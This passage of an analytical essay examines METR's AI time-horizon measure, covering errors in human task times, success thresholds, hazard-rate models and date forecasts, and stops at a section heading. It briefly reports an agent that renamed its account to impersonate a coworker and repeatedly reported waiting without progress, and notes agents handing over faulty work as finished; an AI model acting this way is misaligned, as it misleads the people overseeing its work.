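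METR did not comment on the essay before publication. In its January note, METR argues that errors in the human times hardly affect the trend. Witkin had expected defenders of the chart to make this argument, though the note does not name him. When METR multiplied the task lengths by random errors, the results barely changed. METR argues that even errors that grow with task length should have little effect on the doubling time, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

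That factor is about 13.3 doublings, slightly more than the growth in 50% horizons from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. If METR had overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two and the shortest not at all, the true growth would be 12.3 doublings, and the doubling time over the same years would be only 8% longer. Even a tenfold overestimate would lengthen it by a third, from seven months to a little over nine.

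Witkin answers that the errors are unlikely to be uniform. He argues that real specialists couldn't finish very short tasks much faster than METR's workers did, but might finish many of the long ones far sooner. If so, the horizons grew more slowly than METR's chart shows. He adds that about a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions. Models may have seen these in training, which could raise their scores on some tasks more than on others. Replying to readers on Transformer, he said the graph shouldn't change anyone's mind unless they still doubt that AI is improving at software engineering.

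He is right that errors can vary with task length, but METR's limited evidence on this points the other way. Familiarity with the code seems to shorten brief tasks by the largest factor. On SWE-bench Verified, where task lengths were estimates for someone who already knew the codebase, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 8.6 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks. The two sets of tasks also differ in content, so the choice of human times may not explain the whole gap. But horizons based on the times of people who know the code could well grow faster than METR's.

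Witkin is only partly right about uncertainty. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, independent errors in the human times made the confidence intervals only slightly wider, whereas Witkin had predicted that intervals accounting for uncertainty in those times would be enormous. A bias shared by all the times would not change the growth rate. Witkin's claim that the graph carries no information would require a bias that rises steeply with task length, which he gives reasons to suspect but does not measure.

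### The long tasks nobody timed

Tom Cunningham of METR warned that biased estimates for untimed long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The wide range of task lengths does little to reduce this risk, because a recent speed-up depends on only a few doublings at the long end.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 hours on TH1.1 in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours six months later. That is 1.8 doublings, or one every 3.4 months. If METR had overestimated the length of the tasks that determine the Opus 4.6 figure by a factor of two, but had the shorter ones right, the horizon would have risen from 3.5 to six hours, doubling in almost eight months. An error of this size is well within the usual range for METR's estimates and would remove the acceleration. However, it would have to affect most of the long tasks in the same direction, because independent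 errors would partly cancel out.

There is some reason to suspect that the errors in METR's estimates of task length tend in the same direction. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that nobody completed under METR's timing rules, so METR's main evidence for its length was the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both were paid more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor trusts the tester and says both were honest, but remains uneasy about the incentive. If METR paid other task contributors in the same way, some of its estimates may be too long.

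The same post describes a bias towards times that are too short. METR mostly stopped timed attempts at eight hours, which removed more of the slowest people from the data on hard tasks than on easier ones. A suite that mixes these short times with inflated estimates could exaggerate the difference between timed and untimed tasks. The obvious remedy is to time more people on the long tasks without cutting off the slow ones. For now, the long-run trend is much better supported than the recent acceleration, and forecasts that rely on a doubling time of three or four months depend more heavily on the estimated task lengths.

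### How long agents run

Many reports of long runs give only the running time, without the human time for the same work. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous running as one "agent workday". According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's use of agents rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. 5.7 workdays is about 46 hours of running time, which fits in a 24-hour day only because researchers use several agents at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Four agents running for eleven and a half hours each would produce the same total as one agent running for almost two days.

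An agent workday also differs from a day of human work. For example, OpenAI uses agents to monitor training runs, which can keep an agent busy for as long as the training lasts. A person doing the same job might check the numbers every few hours and do something else in between.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the length that a task requires from the length of the run that an agent produces. A task that needs 20 operations can take 80 if the agent repeatedly fails and retries. Runs can also be long even when each decision is simple. In Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending business, runs exceed 20 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes).

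Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, and the agent had not copied the repository. With a higher limit on running time, the agent might have gone on waiting for days, and this would have appeared in the log as a long run without human intervention.

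Early mistakes in a run are damaging for the same reason. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before an error became visible was 67% of the run. A 30-hour run that followed this pattern would go wrong after about five and a half hours and continue for another 20 before the failure was visible in its output. This is only an illustration, because most of the runs were much shorter and a language model annotated them. But it shows why an agent's running time is a poor measure of how much it has achieved.

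AI developers have advertised runs of more than 30 hours. If an agent made steady progress at four times human speed, 30 hours would correspond to 120 hours of human work, or three working weeks. If it spent most of that time retrying a broken approach, a person might be able to produce the same result in an afternoon. Comparing such a run with a time horizon requires knowing roughly how long a skilled person would take to produce the same result, how many similar runs failed, and whether anyone stepped in.

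The port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The project is much larger than METR's timed tasks, but 11 days is its calendar length, and the human time saved can only be estimated unless people also do the port by hand. Supervision could have taken substantial time, from 11 hours at one hour a day to 88 hours at eight hours a day. A port is also easier to delegate than many projects of its size, because the old program shows how the new one should behave and much of the translation can be divided into separate pieces. The project is therefore good evidence that an agent can contribute to multi-day work under supervision, but weaker evidence that it could have done the same work alone.

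Anthropic's usage data on how long agents work between human turns comes closer to measuring supervision. It covers ordinary use, where people can interrupt, so it avoids the selection bias of advertising only the longest successful run. It still can't replace a time horizon, because a faster model may finish the same work sooner, which would shorten the gap between turns even as the agent became more capable. The gap also depends on how cautious the user is, since people may interrupt an agent that is doing well or leave a stuck one running overnight.

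## Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

Extending METR's trend to multi-day work assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for agents, and that each doubling of human time adds about the same amount of difficulty. If both assumptions hold, going from 16 hours to 32 should take roughly as much improvement as going from 16 minutes to 32 did. METR's data support the first assumption fairly well, at least on average. The second is less secure, and Fithian's reanalysis found a range of task lengths where it fails.

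### Why longer tasks tend to be harder

Kwa and colleagues averaged their models' success rates on each task and compared the averages with the logarithm of the time humans took. Human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in success (R² ≈ 0.83). This is a strong fit for such a crude measure, but the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would rank a day of research engineering as harder than choosing a file from a list. Among tasks of similar length, difficulty for models varied widely.

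Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimated how hard each task was from the models' passes and failures alone, then compared the result with human time. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together. It rates candidates as strong if they get hard questions right, where a hard question is one that even strong candidates tend to get wrong.

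On METR's original 170 tasks, estimated difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles, the R² between predicted and recorded human times was only 0.45, even though Liu and colleagues left out the puzzles that no model could solve. Still, 92% of those predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded times. Human time also seems to track difficulty less closely when agents operate ordinary computer programs. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), 44% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were hard for agents.

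The usual explanation for the link between human time and difficulty for AI is that longer tasks involve more steps, any of which can go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete ten steps without error 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, its success rate per step is effectively 99.5%, and it completes 61% of the 100-step tasks.

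Kwa and colleagues read failed runs by two older models and saw signs that the newer one recovered better from mistakes. In 12 of its 31 failures, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, whereas o1 did so in two of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early, compared with a quarter of GPT-4's, though o1 was failing at harder tasks. Avoiding loops should help an agent most on long tasks, where it has more chances to get stuck.

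### Tasks that don't fit the pattern

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord takes the clear trend in METR's time horizons as a sign that human time measures something real. He also notes that some simple spatial puzzles are quick for people but hard for AI, while AI can quickly do other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis think such cases make human time an arbitrary yardstick. How long a person takes to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the passage's length. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for five years, so songwriting has no obvious place on METR's axis. They also call GPT-4's four-minute horizon arbitrary, because one could probably assemble a reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering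 tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another set that take 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right.

METR's definition of a task deals with part of this objection. A longer passage only adds more of the same work, which METR doesn't count as making a task longer. Kwa and colleagues agree that a horizon always depends on the choice of tasks. But a new set of tasks that shifted every model's horizon by the same factor would leave the doubling time unchanged.

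Forecast dates would still move a lot, because the gap between 30 seconds and 20 minutes is 5.3 doublings, or 19 months at the recent pace. Someone whose job contains many tasks that are quick for people but hard for agents should expect to wait much longer than METR's chart suggests.

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark produced a more puzzling result. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes the benchmark as a set of over 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork, worth up to $32,000 each. Better-paid jobs should generally take longer, but according to METR's January note, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and the note's author still didn't know why.

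Price may be a poor measure of time, since a client may pay more because a bug is urgent or because few freelancers know the software. The result also concerns older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which completed 26% of the programming jobs. Yet the note's author had expected price to be a decent stand-in for hours, and these were real jobs for clients. Because there are no recorded hours for the same jobs, the finding is only modest evidence against the link between length and difficulty in real software work.

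### Comparing different kinds of difficulty

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions whether a time horizon makes sense even for people. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be strange to call the voyage three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal by hand, factoring an enormous number and persuading a president to end a war are all difficult in different ways. The essay also doubts that a time horizon could describe what made Isaac Newton so productive.

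Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to METR's human workers and measured a 50% horizon of around 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because workers sometimes lacked the right expertise and the pay scheme encouraged them to give up early. A human horizon measured this way therefore partly reflects pay and motivation, which makes it a poor standard for judging agents.

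Readers of the essay replied that AI systems have different limits from people, so a measure of little use for understanding human genius might still describe AI well. Another reply compared METR's trend to scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction errors to the scale of its training. Researchers rely on scaling laws even though those haven't been derived from first principles either. The essay's author accepted that a measure can be useful without a sound theory, but thought there was more evidence for scaling laws than for METR's trend.

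The comparison with scaling laws is most convincing for short extrapolations. A two-day software task resembles an eight-hour one in most respects, so it hardly matters that no single scale of difficulty covers both programming and polar exploration. The missing scale is a much bigger problem if a forecaster uses the same trend line to predict scientific discoveries.

### Whether every doubling is the same step

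*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no interval scale, a scale on which one unit is the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius is for temperature. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is about two and a half times that of Claude Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

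Lewis finds the logarithmic reading more plausible because he suspects the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty. A question from a graduate maths exam might take him weeks with a textbook and a doctoral student far less, but he doubts the student's ability is that many times greater. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a rise of about six percentage points in the share of the suite completed. AI could therefore be improving steadily while the horizon grows exponentially, because harder tasks take people so much longer.

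This is a good reason not to say that AI becomes twice as capable every few months. But a forecast of multi-day work only needs the date when the horizon reaches 16 or 40 hours, and an hour of human work is a consistent unit. Lewis accepts extending a trend to a chosen threshold, as long as forecasters also ask what the threshold means for real work. They must still assume that future doublings will happen as quickly as past ones, which is doubtful if some doublings are harder than others.

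### The flat stretch from two to 30 minutes

Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and 26 AI models. METR's logistic curve implies that the log-odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)), fall by a fixed amount each time human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian let the amount vary:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − β f(log t)

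Here a is the AI model's ability, and f converts human time t into difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian modeled f as a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and did not let it decrease as t increases. METR had tried splines before without improving its predictions, probably because it fitted a separate one for each AI model. Nguyen and Fithian used the same f and β for all 26 AI models, so each model's results helped determine the curve.

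They also built a fuller version with item-response theory, in which each task has its own difficulty. That difficulty can be above or below what the task's length predicts, and tasks in the same family tend to deviate in the same direction. The fuller version also gives less weight to extra attempts at the same task, because they add little information. If repeated attempts were independent, an AI model should pass all its attempts or fail all of them on about 60% of tasks, but this happened 83% of the time.

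To test both versions, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions did better than a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest models, the curves were almost identical to the straight-line version, so the correction barely changes recent horizons.

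Some invented numbers show why the nearly flat stretch of the fitted curve makes equal multiples unequal. Suppose that β is 1 and that difficulty is 4 for three-minute tasks, 4.5 for 30-minute tasks and 7 for five-hour tasks:

| Agent's ability | Success on 3-minute tasks | Success on 30-minute tasks | Success on 5-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 38% | 5% | 3 minutes |
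| 4.5 | 62% | 50% | 8% | 30 minutes |
| 7 | 95% | 92% | 50% | 5 hours |

The agent's ability has to rise by 0.5 to extend its horizon from three minutes to 30, and by another 2.5 to extend it tenfold again. The two increases in horizon would look the same on METR's chart.

It is unclear why the curve is flat there. One possible reason is that the time METR's workers spent on instructions and submission made up a widely varying share of the time recorded for short tasks, so the recorded time may be a poor guide to how hard the work itself was. The overall R² can be high despite the flat stretch, because that stretch covers a small part of a range that runs from seconds to more than a day.

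### What this means for past acceleration

METR's chart hardly exaggerates how much AI models' ability grew in 2023 and 2024, even though the leading horizon passed through the flat stretch between the releases of GPT-4 and o1. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities, rescaled to METR's axis, the points almost coincided with METR's own (R² = 0.996).

This happens because METR's method uses a model's results on every task, and only some of those tasks fall in the flat stretch. The straight line therefore tracks overall ability well but converts it into the wrong number of minutes for models in the affected range. Some of the corrected horizons fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. The flat stretch probably did not cause the faster growth since 2024, since the estimated abilities follow almost the same path.

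Lewis proposes a different artefact, in which steady progress appears to speed up as models move from one collection of tasks to another. METR's shortest tasks are single steps from SWAA, while most of the others come from HCAST and require many steps. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% per step barely changes success on a single-step task but raises it from 37% to 61% on a 100-step task. Lewis notes that the trend bends in 2024, at about the point where models moved from SWAA to HCAST. Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates can't show whether Lewis is right, because they come from the same mix of tasks.

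If Lewis is right, the bend is weak evidence that AI research sped up, but horizons wouldn't necessarily return to their slower pace. On his account, the single-step tasks made early progress look too slow, so the recent rate could still be the better guide to longer tasks that resemble HCAST.

### Extending the line past 30 hours

The longest task in TH1.1 takes 30 hours, so the reanalysis cannot convert human time to difficulty beyond that point. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the nearly straight line to continue. The curve could flatten again if a 60-hour project mostly requires more of what agents already do in 30-hour ones. It could become steeper if longer projects depend on early decisions whose faults only appear days later.

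The consequences depend on how far the forecast goes. Suppose that agents' abilities keep growing at the rate that now doubles the horizon every 3.6 months:

| Difficulty of each doubling beyond 30 hours | Time from 30 to 40 hours (one week of work) | Time from 30 to 167 hours (one month of work) |
|---|---|---|
| Half as hard as now | 0.7 months | 4.5 months |
| As hard as now | 1.5 months | 9 months |
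| Twice as hard as now | 3 months | 18 months |

In these examples, the forecast date for a one-week horizon varies by only about ten weeks because one week is so close to the measured range. The date for a one-month horizon varies by over a year, and the flat stretch in the existing data shows that the curve can change by much more than a factor of two.

TH2 includes longer tasks, so researchers could now try to extend the curve, but METR estimated the lengths of the tasks it added. If it overestimated the longest ones, agents would do surprisingly well on them for their estimated length, and the curve would look flat there even if difficulty kept rising with the true human time. Researchers would need to time people on at least some of these tasks to tell whether a flat curve reflects a real leveling off in difficulty or overestimated lengths.

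## The choice of success threshold: 50%, 80% and higher

In December 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest it had measured until then. The model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Both figures come from the same test runs, but the difference in required success rate puts them 3.4 doublings apart.

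METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Published figures for its 80% horizon range from 3 hours and 6 minutes to Naam's four hours. The one-week horizon that Faisal relays for GPT-6 Astra is presumably a 50% figure. If Astra's 80% horizon is four to eleven times shorter, roughly as for the two Claude models, it would reach 80% success only on tasks of about four to ten hours, which is short of multi-day work.

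### Why METR reports 50%

METR concentrates on 50% because it can usually measure that point of the curve most accurately. An attempt at a task gives the most information about an agent's limit when success and failure are equally likely. Statisticians measure this information with p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. It is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.16 at 80% and about 0.01 at 99%. An attempt at a task the agent completes 99% of the time therefore gives about one twenty-fifth as much information as an attempt at one it completes half the time.

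Horizons at success thresholds other than 50% also depend on the noisy slope β. In its January note, METR describes the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought" that served as a robustness check.

The 50% threshold loses some of its advantage once an agent passes most of the suite, as Claude Opus 4.6 does. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is at the edge of what TH1.1 can measure, but its 80% horizon falls among tasks of three or four hours, where the suite has more data. For the strongest models, the 80% figure may therefore be better supported, though it still depends on the fitted slope.

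### How often an agent needs to succeed

Suppose a task would take a person 16 hours and someone can reliably check an agent's result in two. If the agent fails, a person does the task from scratch. At a 50% success rate, delegating requires two hours of checking plus, on average, eight hours of redoing failed work, which saves six hours. Delegating saves time at any success rate above 12.5%.

Now suppose that nobody checks the agent's work, and that an unnoticed failure takes 800 hours to fix later, perhaps because it corrupts customer records. Delegation still saves 16 hours each time, so it saves time overall only if the agent fails less than once in 50 attempts. This corresponds to the 98% success rate in METR's January note. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggests that real-world tasks often require 95% or more, with self-driving cars as the classic example, but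 says it isn't clear what the right level is in general.

A 50% horizon is therefore quite informative for someone who will check the result, but much less informative for forecasts of unsupervised work, which mostly concern results that no one will check.

### Converting one threshold into another

METR's logistic curve gives a horizon for any success rate p. Solving its formula for task length gives:

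t_p = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon h is 289 minutes and the 80% horizon is 27 minutes. At 80%, (1 − p) / p is one quarter, so (1/4)^(1/β) must equal 27/289, which gives β = ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.58. At 90%, (1 − p) / p is one ninth, and the formula gives a horizon of just under seven minutes. The table shows the horizons at other thresholds, alongside those of an agent with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1.

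| Success rate | Horizon with Opus 4.5's slope (0.58) | Horizon with a slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 72 min |
| 90% | 7 min | 32 min |
| 95% | 2 min | 15 min |
| 98% | 22 seconds | 6 min |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 3 min |

With a slope of 1, the horizon is inversely proportional to the odds of success, so the 80% horizon (odds of four to one) is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Epoch AI used this relationship when Claude 3.7 Sonnet led METR's chart, with a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. It estimated a 99% horizon of less than a minute.

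The choice of slope changes the 99% horizon in the table by a factor of about 26 but doesn't affect the 50% horizon. The slope behind Opus 4.5's pair was probably too flat, because METR calculated it before removing the penalty that flattened every curve. The 99% horizon of seven seconds is therefore probably an underestimate, even if the logistic curve is right.

If all agents had the same slope, the horizon at each success threshold would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and all horizons would double at the same pace. METR expects roughly this at high success rates, since its 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. But Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about twice GPT-5's, while its 80% horizon was no longer than those of older models. This could easily be noise in one model's slope. If new models kept improving mainly on long tasks, though, the 50% trend would overstate how quickly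 agents were becoming reliable.

### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet

The numbers in the lower half of the table are calculated from a fitted curve, and METR's January note gives several reasons not to trust them. A two-parameter curve can't fit the success rates on short and long tasks separately. If an agent learns to complete a few more very long tasks, its curve gets flatter, so its 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on any short task. METR would recommend a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one, but its own suite had too few.

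METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon. It doesn't explain the number, but an agent that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so a perfect record on that many would be reasonable evidence of a failure rate below 1%. With one band for each doubling from a minute to 16 hours, METR would need about 3,000 tasks, and TH1.1 has 228.

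For multi-day work, the cost would be much greater. One successful human attempt at each of 300 tasks lasting 16 hours would take 4,800 hours, nearly twice as long as all the human attempts that Kwa and colleagues used. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, that would cost $240,000 for one band, before counting failed attempts.

The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken or unfair, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon to be zero. Variety matters because a suite may lack the kinds of task that an agent fails in real use. Adding more tasks similar to those already in the suite would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't fill that gap.

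### Constant and falling hazard rates

A theory of why agents fail could in principle fill the gap in the data. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of a fatal error in the next minute of human time is always the same if it has made none so far. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then:

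p = 2^(−t/h)

In this model, an agent that has worked on a task for five hours without failing has the same chance of getting through the next hour as it had of getting through the first. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and the 50% horizon h corresponds to their half-life. Ord justifies the model by treating a task as a chain of steps.

With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.014 times the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 would then have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure.

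Hamilton (2026) tested a more general model in a blog post that compares agents to large mammals, which may live long because their bodies evolved better error correction. He used the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for analysing survival times:

p = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the overall time scale, and k determines how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. For every AI model, Hamilton estimated a k significantly below 1, typically around 0.6, which means that the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the agent gets twice as far into the task. The estimate for people was 0.37.

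Ord accepted this result in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and gave up his assumption of a constant hazard. He noted that k had changed little as models improved, and that progress had come almost entirely from changes in λ, which lower the hazard by the same factor throughout a task.

Forecasts well beyond the 50% horizon depend heavily on k. The table shows forecasts under three values of k for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

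| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical AI model (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 45 min |
| 99% horizon | 14 min | 50 seconds | Less than 1 second |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 18% | 30% | 38% |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower k makes success more likely on very long tasks but less likely on short ones. The implausible last entry for the 99% horizon is a sign that the Weibull curve, too, breaks down far from the data. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better overall, and it predicts 99% horizons about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

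### Evidence that errors build up

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured accuracy at each step of a run instead of inferring it from overall success. It tested nine mostly small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on artificial tasks with an exactly known number of steps. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

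The average includes steps taken after an agent had already gone wrong, so its decline doesn't necessarily mean that the hazard is rising. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from an error. If one mistake ruins the steps that follow it, average accuracy will fall during a run even when the chance of a first mistake stays constant.

Cleaner evidence comes from a task in which the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, opening each one to find out where the next led. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, always succeeded on chains of two or four links and succeeded 87% of the time on chains of eight. A constant hazard would imply about 76% on chains of 16, but the model's success rate was only 13%. The results for each length appear to come from about 15 runs, which is enough to make the drop convincing for this model and task but not to establish a general law. Following artificial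 links is also very different from a two-day software project, in which an agent can test its work and go back.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Mittal's result doesn't necessarily contradict Hamilton's. METR runs each task only at its full length, so its curve compares different tasks, not the same task at different lengths. Such a curve can show a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within each task.

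Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The last column extrapolates from the average success rate at one hour, assuming a constant hazard.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Constant-hazard prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% | 53% |
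| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 71% | Under 1% | 36% | 8% |
| 16 hours | 50% | Almost 0% | 25% | Under 1% |

The average success rate falls more and more slowly because nearly all the remaining successes come from easy tasks. Anyone who saw only the averages might conclude that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved in November that when the slope β of METR's curve is 1 or less, the curve can't show whether the hazard within a task is constant, falling or rising. All three can produce exactly the same curve, given suitable differences between tasks. The slope is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Claude Opus 4.5. Ord had mentioned the underlying problem in a footnote in 2025. The proof rests on classical results about survival data, so it is much more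 secure than any particular estimate of the hazard.

Repeated runs can help, because they show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In the example, an agent that attempts a one-hour task twice has a 58% chance of succeeding both times. If all one-hour tasks were equally difficult, the chance would be 73% squared, or 53%.

The average success rate on two-hour tasks is also 58%, because under a constant hazard, two one-hour runs are as likely to succeed as a single two-hour run. If the hazard rises during a task, the two one-hour runs are more likely to succeed, since neither reaches the second hour, when the hazard is higher. In Zhao's model, the chance of two successes at length t equals the chance of one success at length 2^(1/k) × t, so researchers can estimate k by comparing the curves for one and two successes.

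Zhao applied this to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the TH1 data, the estimates suggested a rising hazard for all five frontier models. In the TH1.1 data, nine of ten frontier models showed a rising hazard when Zhao used all tasks, but none clearly did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

These estimates require several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even if the assumptions hold, k above 1 could mean either that errors build up during a task or that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time a task takes humans. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to run agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task. The paper is also a single-author preprint for which AI assistants did much of the derivation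 and wrote the code, although Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results.

Repeated runs also measure reliability more directly. Zhao cites a preprint by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. This length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If failures were random among tasks of the same length, the agent would need an 84% success rate on each run, and the horizon would shrink more than fivefold even with a slope of 1.

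Failures cluster on particular tasks, so someone who delegates the same kind of job every week can learn whether the agent handles it and may then get far better than 50% reliability. A new multi-day project has no such record, and rerunning the agent after a failure helps less than it would if attempts were independent.

### Marcus's objection and the comparison with people

When METR published its result for Mythos Preview in May 2026, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. Marcus replied that this was true only at an arbitrary 50% success level, and that METR's tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He argued that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI, and that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address it at all.

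Marcus is right about the level of reliability. A 50% horizon of 16 hours could go with an 80% horizon of five hours or of one, and Naam estimates the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks at only 16 minutes. But Marcus goes too far if he means that the graph gives no evidence about whether reliability is improving, since he acknowledges that METR's 80% graph has the same general shape. As he says, there are no data to show whether the trend continues at 95% or 99%.

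A common reply to the objection that 50% is too low a threshold for AI is that people fail long tasks too. The people METR paid to attempt its tasks had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, less than a third of Claude Opus 4.5's, and they succeeded less than half the time on a typical two-hour task. According to Epoch AI, they completed nearly all four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour ones.

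This reply isn't very strong, because poorly matched expertise and the pay scheme lowered the workers' success rates. Few employers would accept a 50% failure rate from a developer they had chosen for a project.

One proposal replaces the fixed threshold with the point where the success curves of AI and people cross. The AI's horizon is then the longest task on which it does at least as well as people. For two logistic curves, the crossing point t satisfies:

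log t = (β_A log h_A − β_H log h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

where A stands for the AI and H for the people. On METR's data, this gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 3.7 million working years. The absurd figure arises because the two curves had almost the same slope. The bottom of the fraction was close to zero, so the crossing point lay far beyond any real task.

If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the same calculation would give a horizon of 35.9 minutes. The projected date when AI would match people at every length would move much less, from early to late 2026. But the crossing point is useless as a measure of any one model until METR has better results from people on long tasks.

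An agent that succeeds as often as a person could still be less safe to leave unsupervised. A developer who gets stuck on a two-day job will usually say so before the two days are over, and a colleague can step in. An agent may instead hand over a faulty result as finished, and the person relying on it may not discover the failure until much later.

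## From doubling times to dates

Turning the trend into a date takes one line of arithmetic:

crossing date = start date + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

The start date is the release date of the model that supplies the starting horizon, and the logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. A 16-hour horizon has to grow 2.5-fold, or 1.32 doublings, to reach 40 hours. If each doubling takes four months, a model with a 40-hour horizon should appear a little over five months later.

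An error in the current horizon moves every forecast date by the same amount, while an error in the doubling time moves later dates more. If the current horizon is 16 hours and the true doubling time is one month longer than assumed, a 40-hour horizon arrives about six weeks later than forecast and a horizon of one working year arrives seven months later.

### Why published doubling times differ

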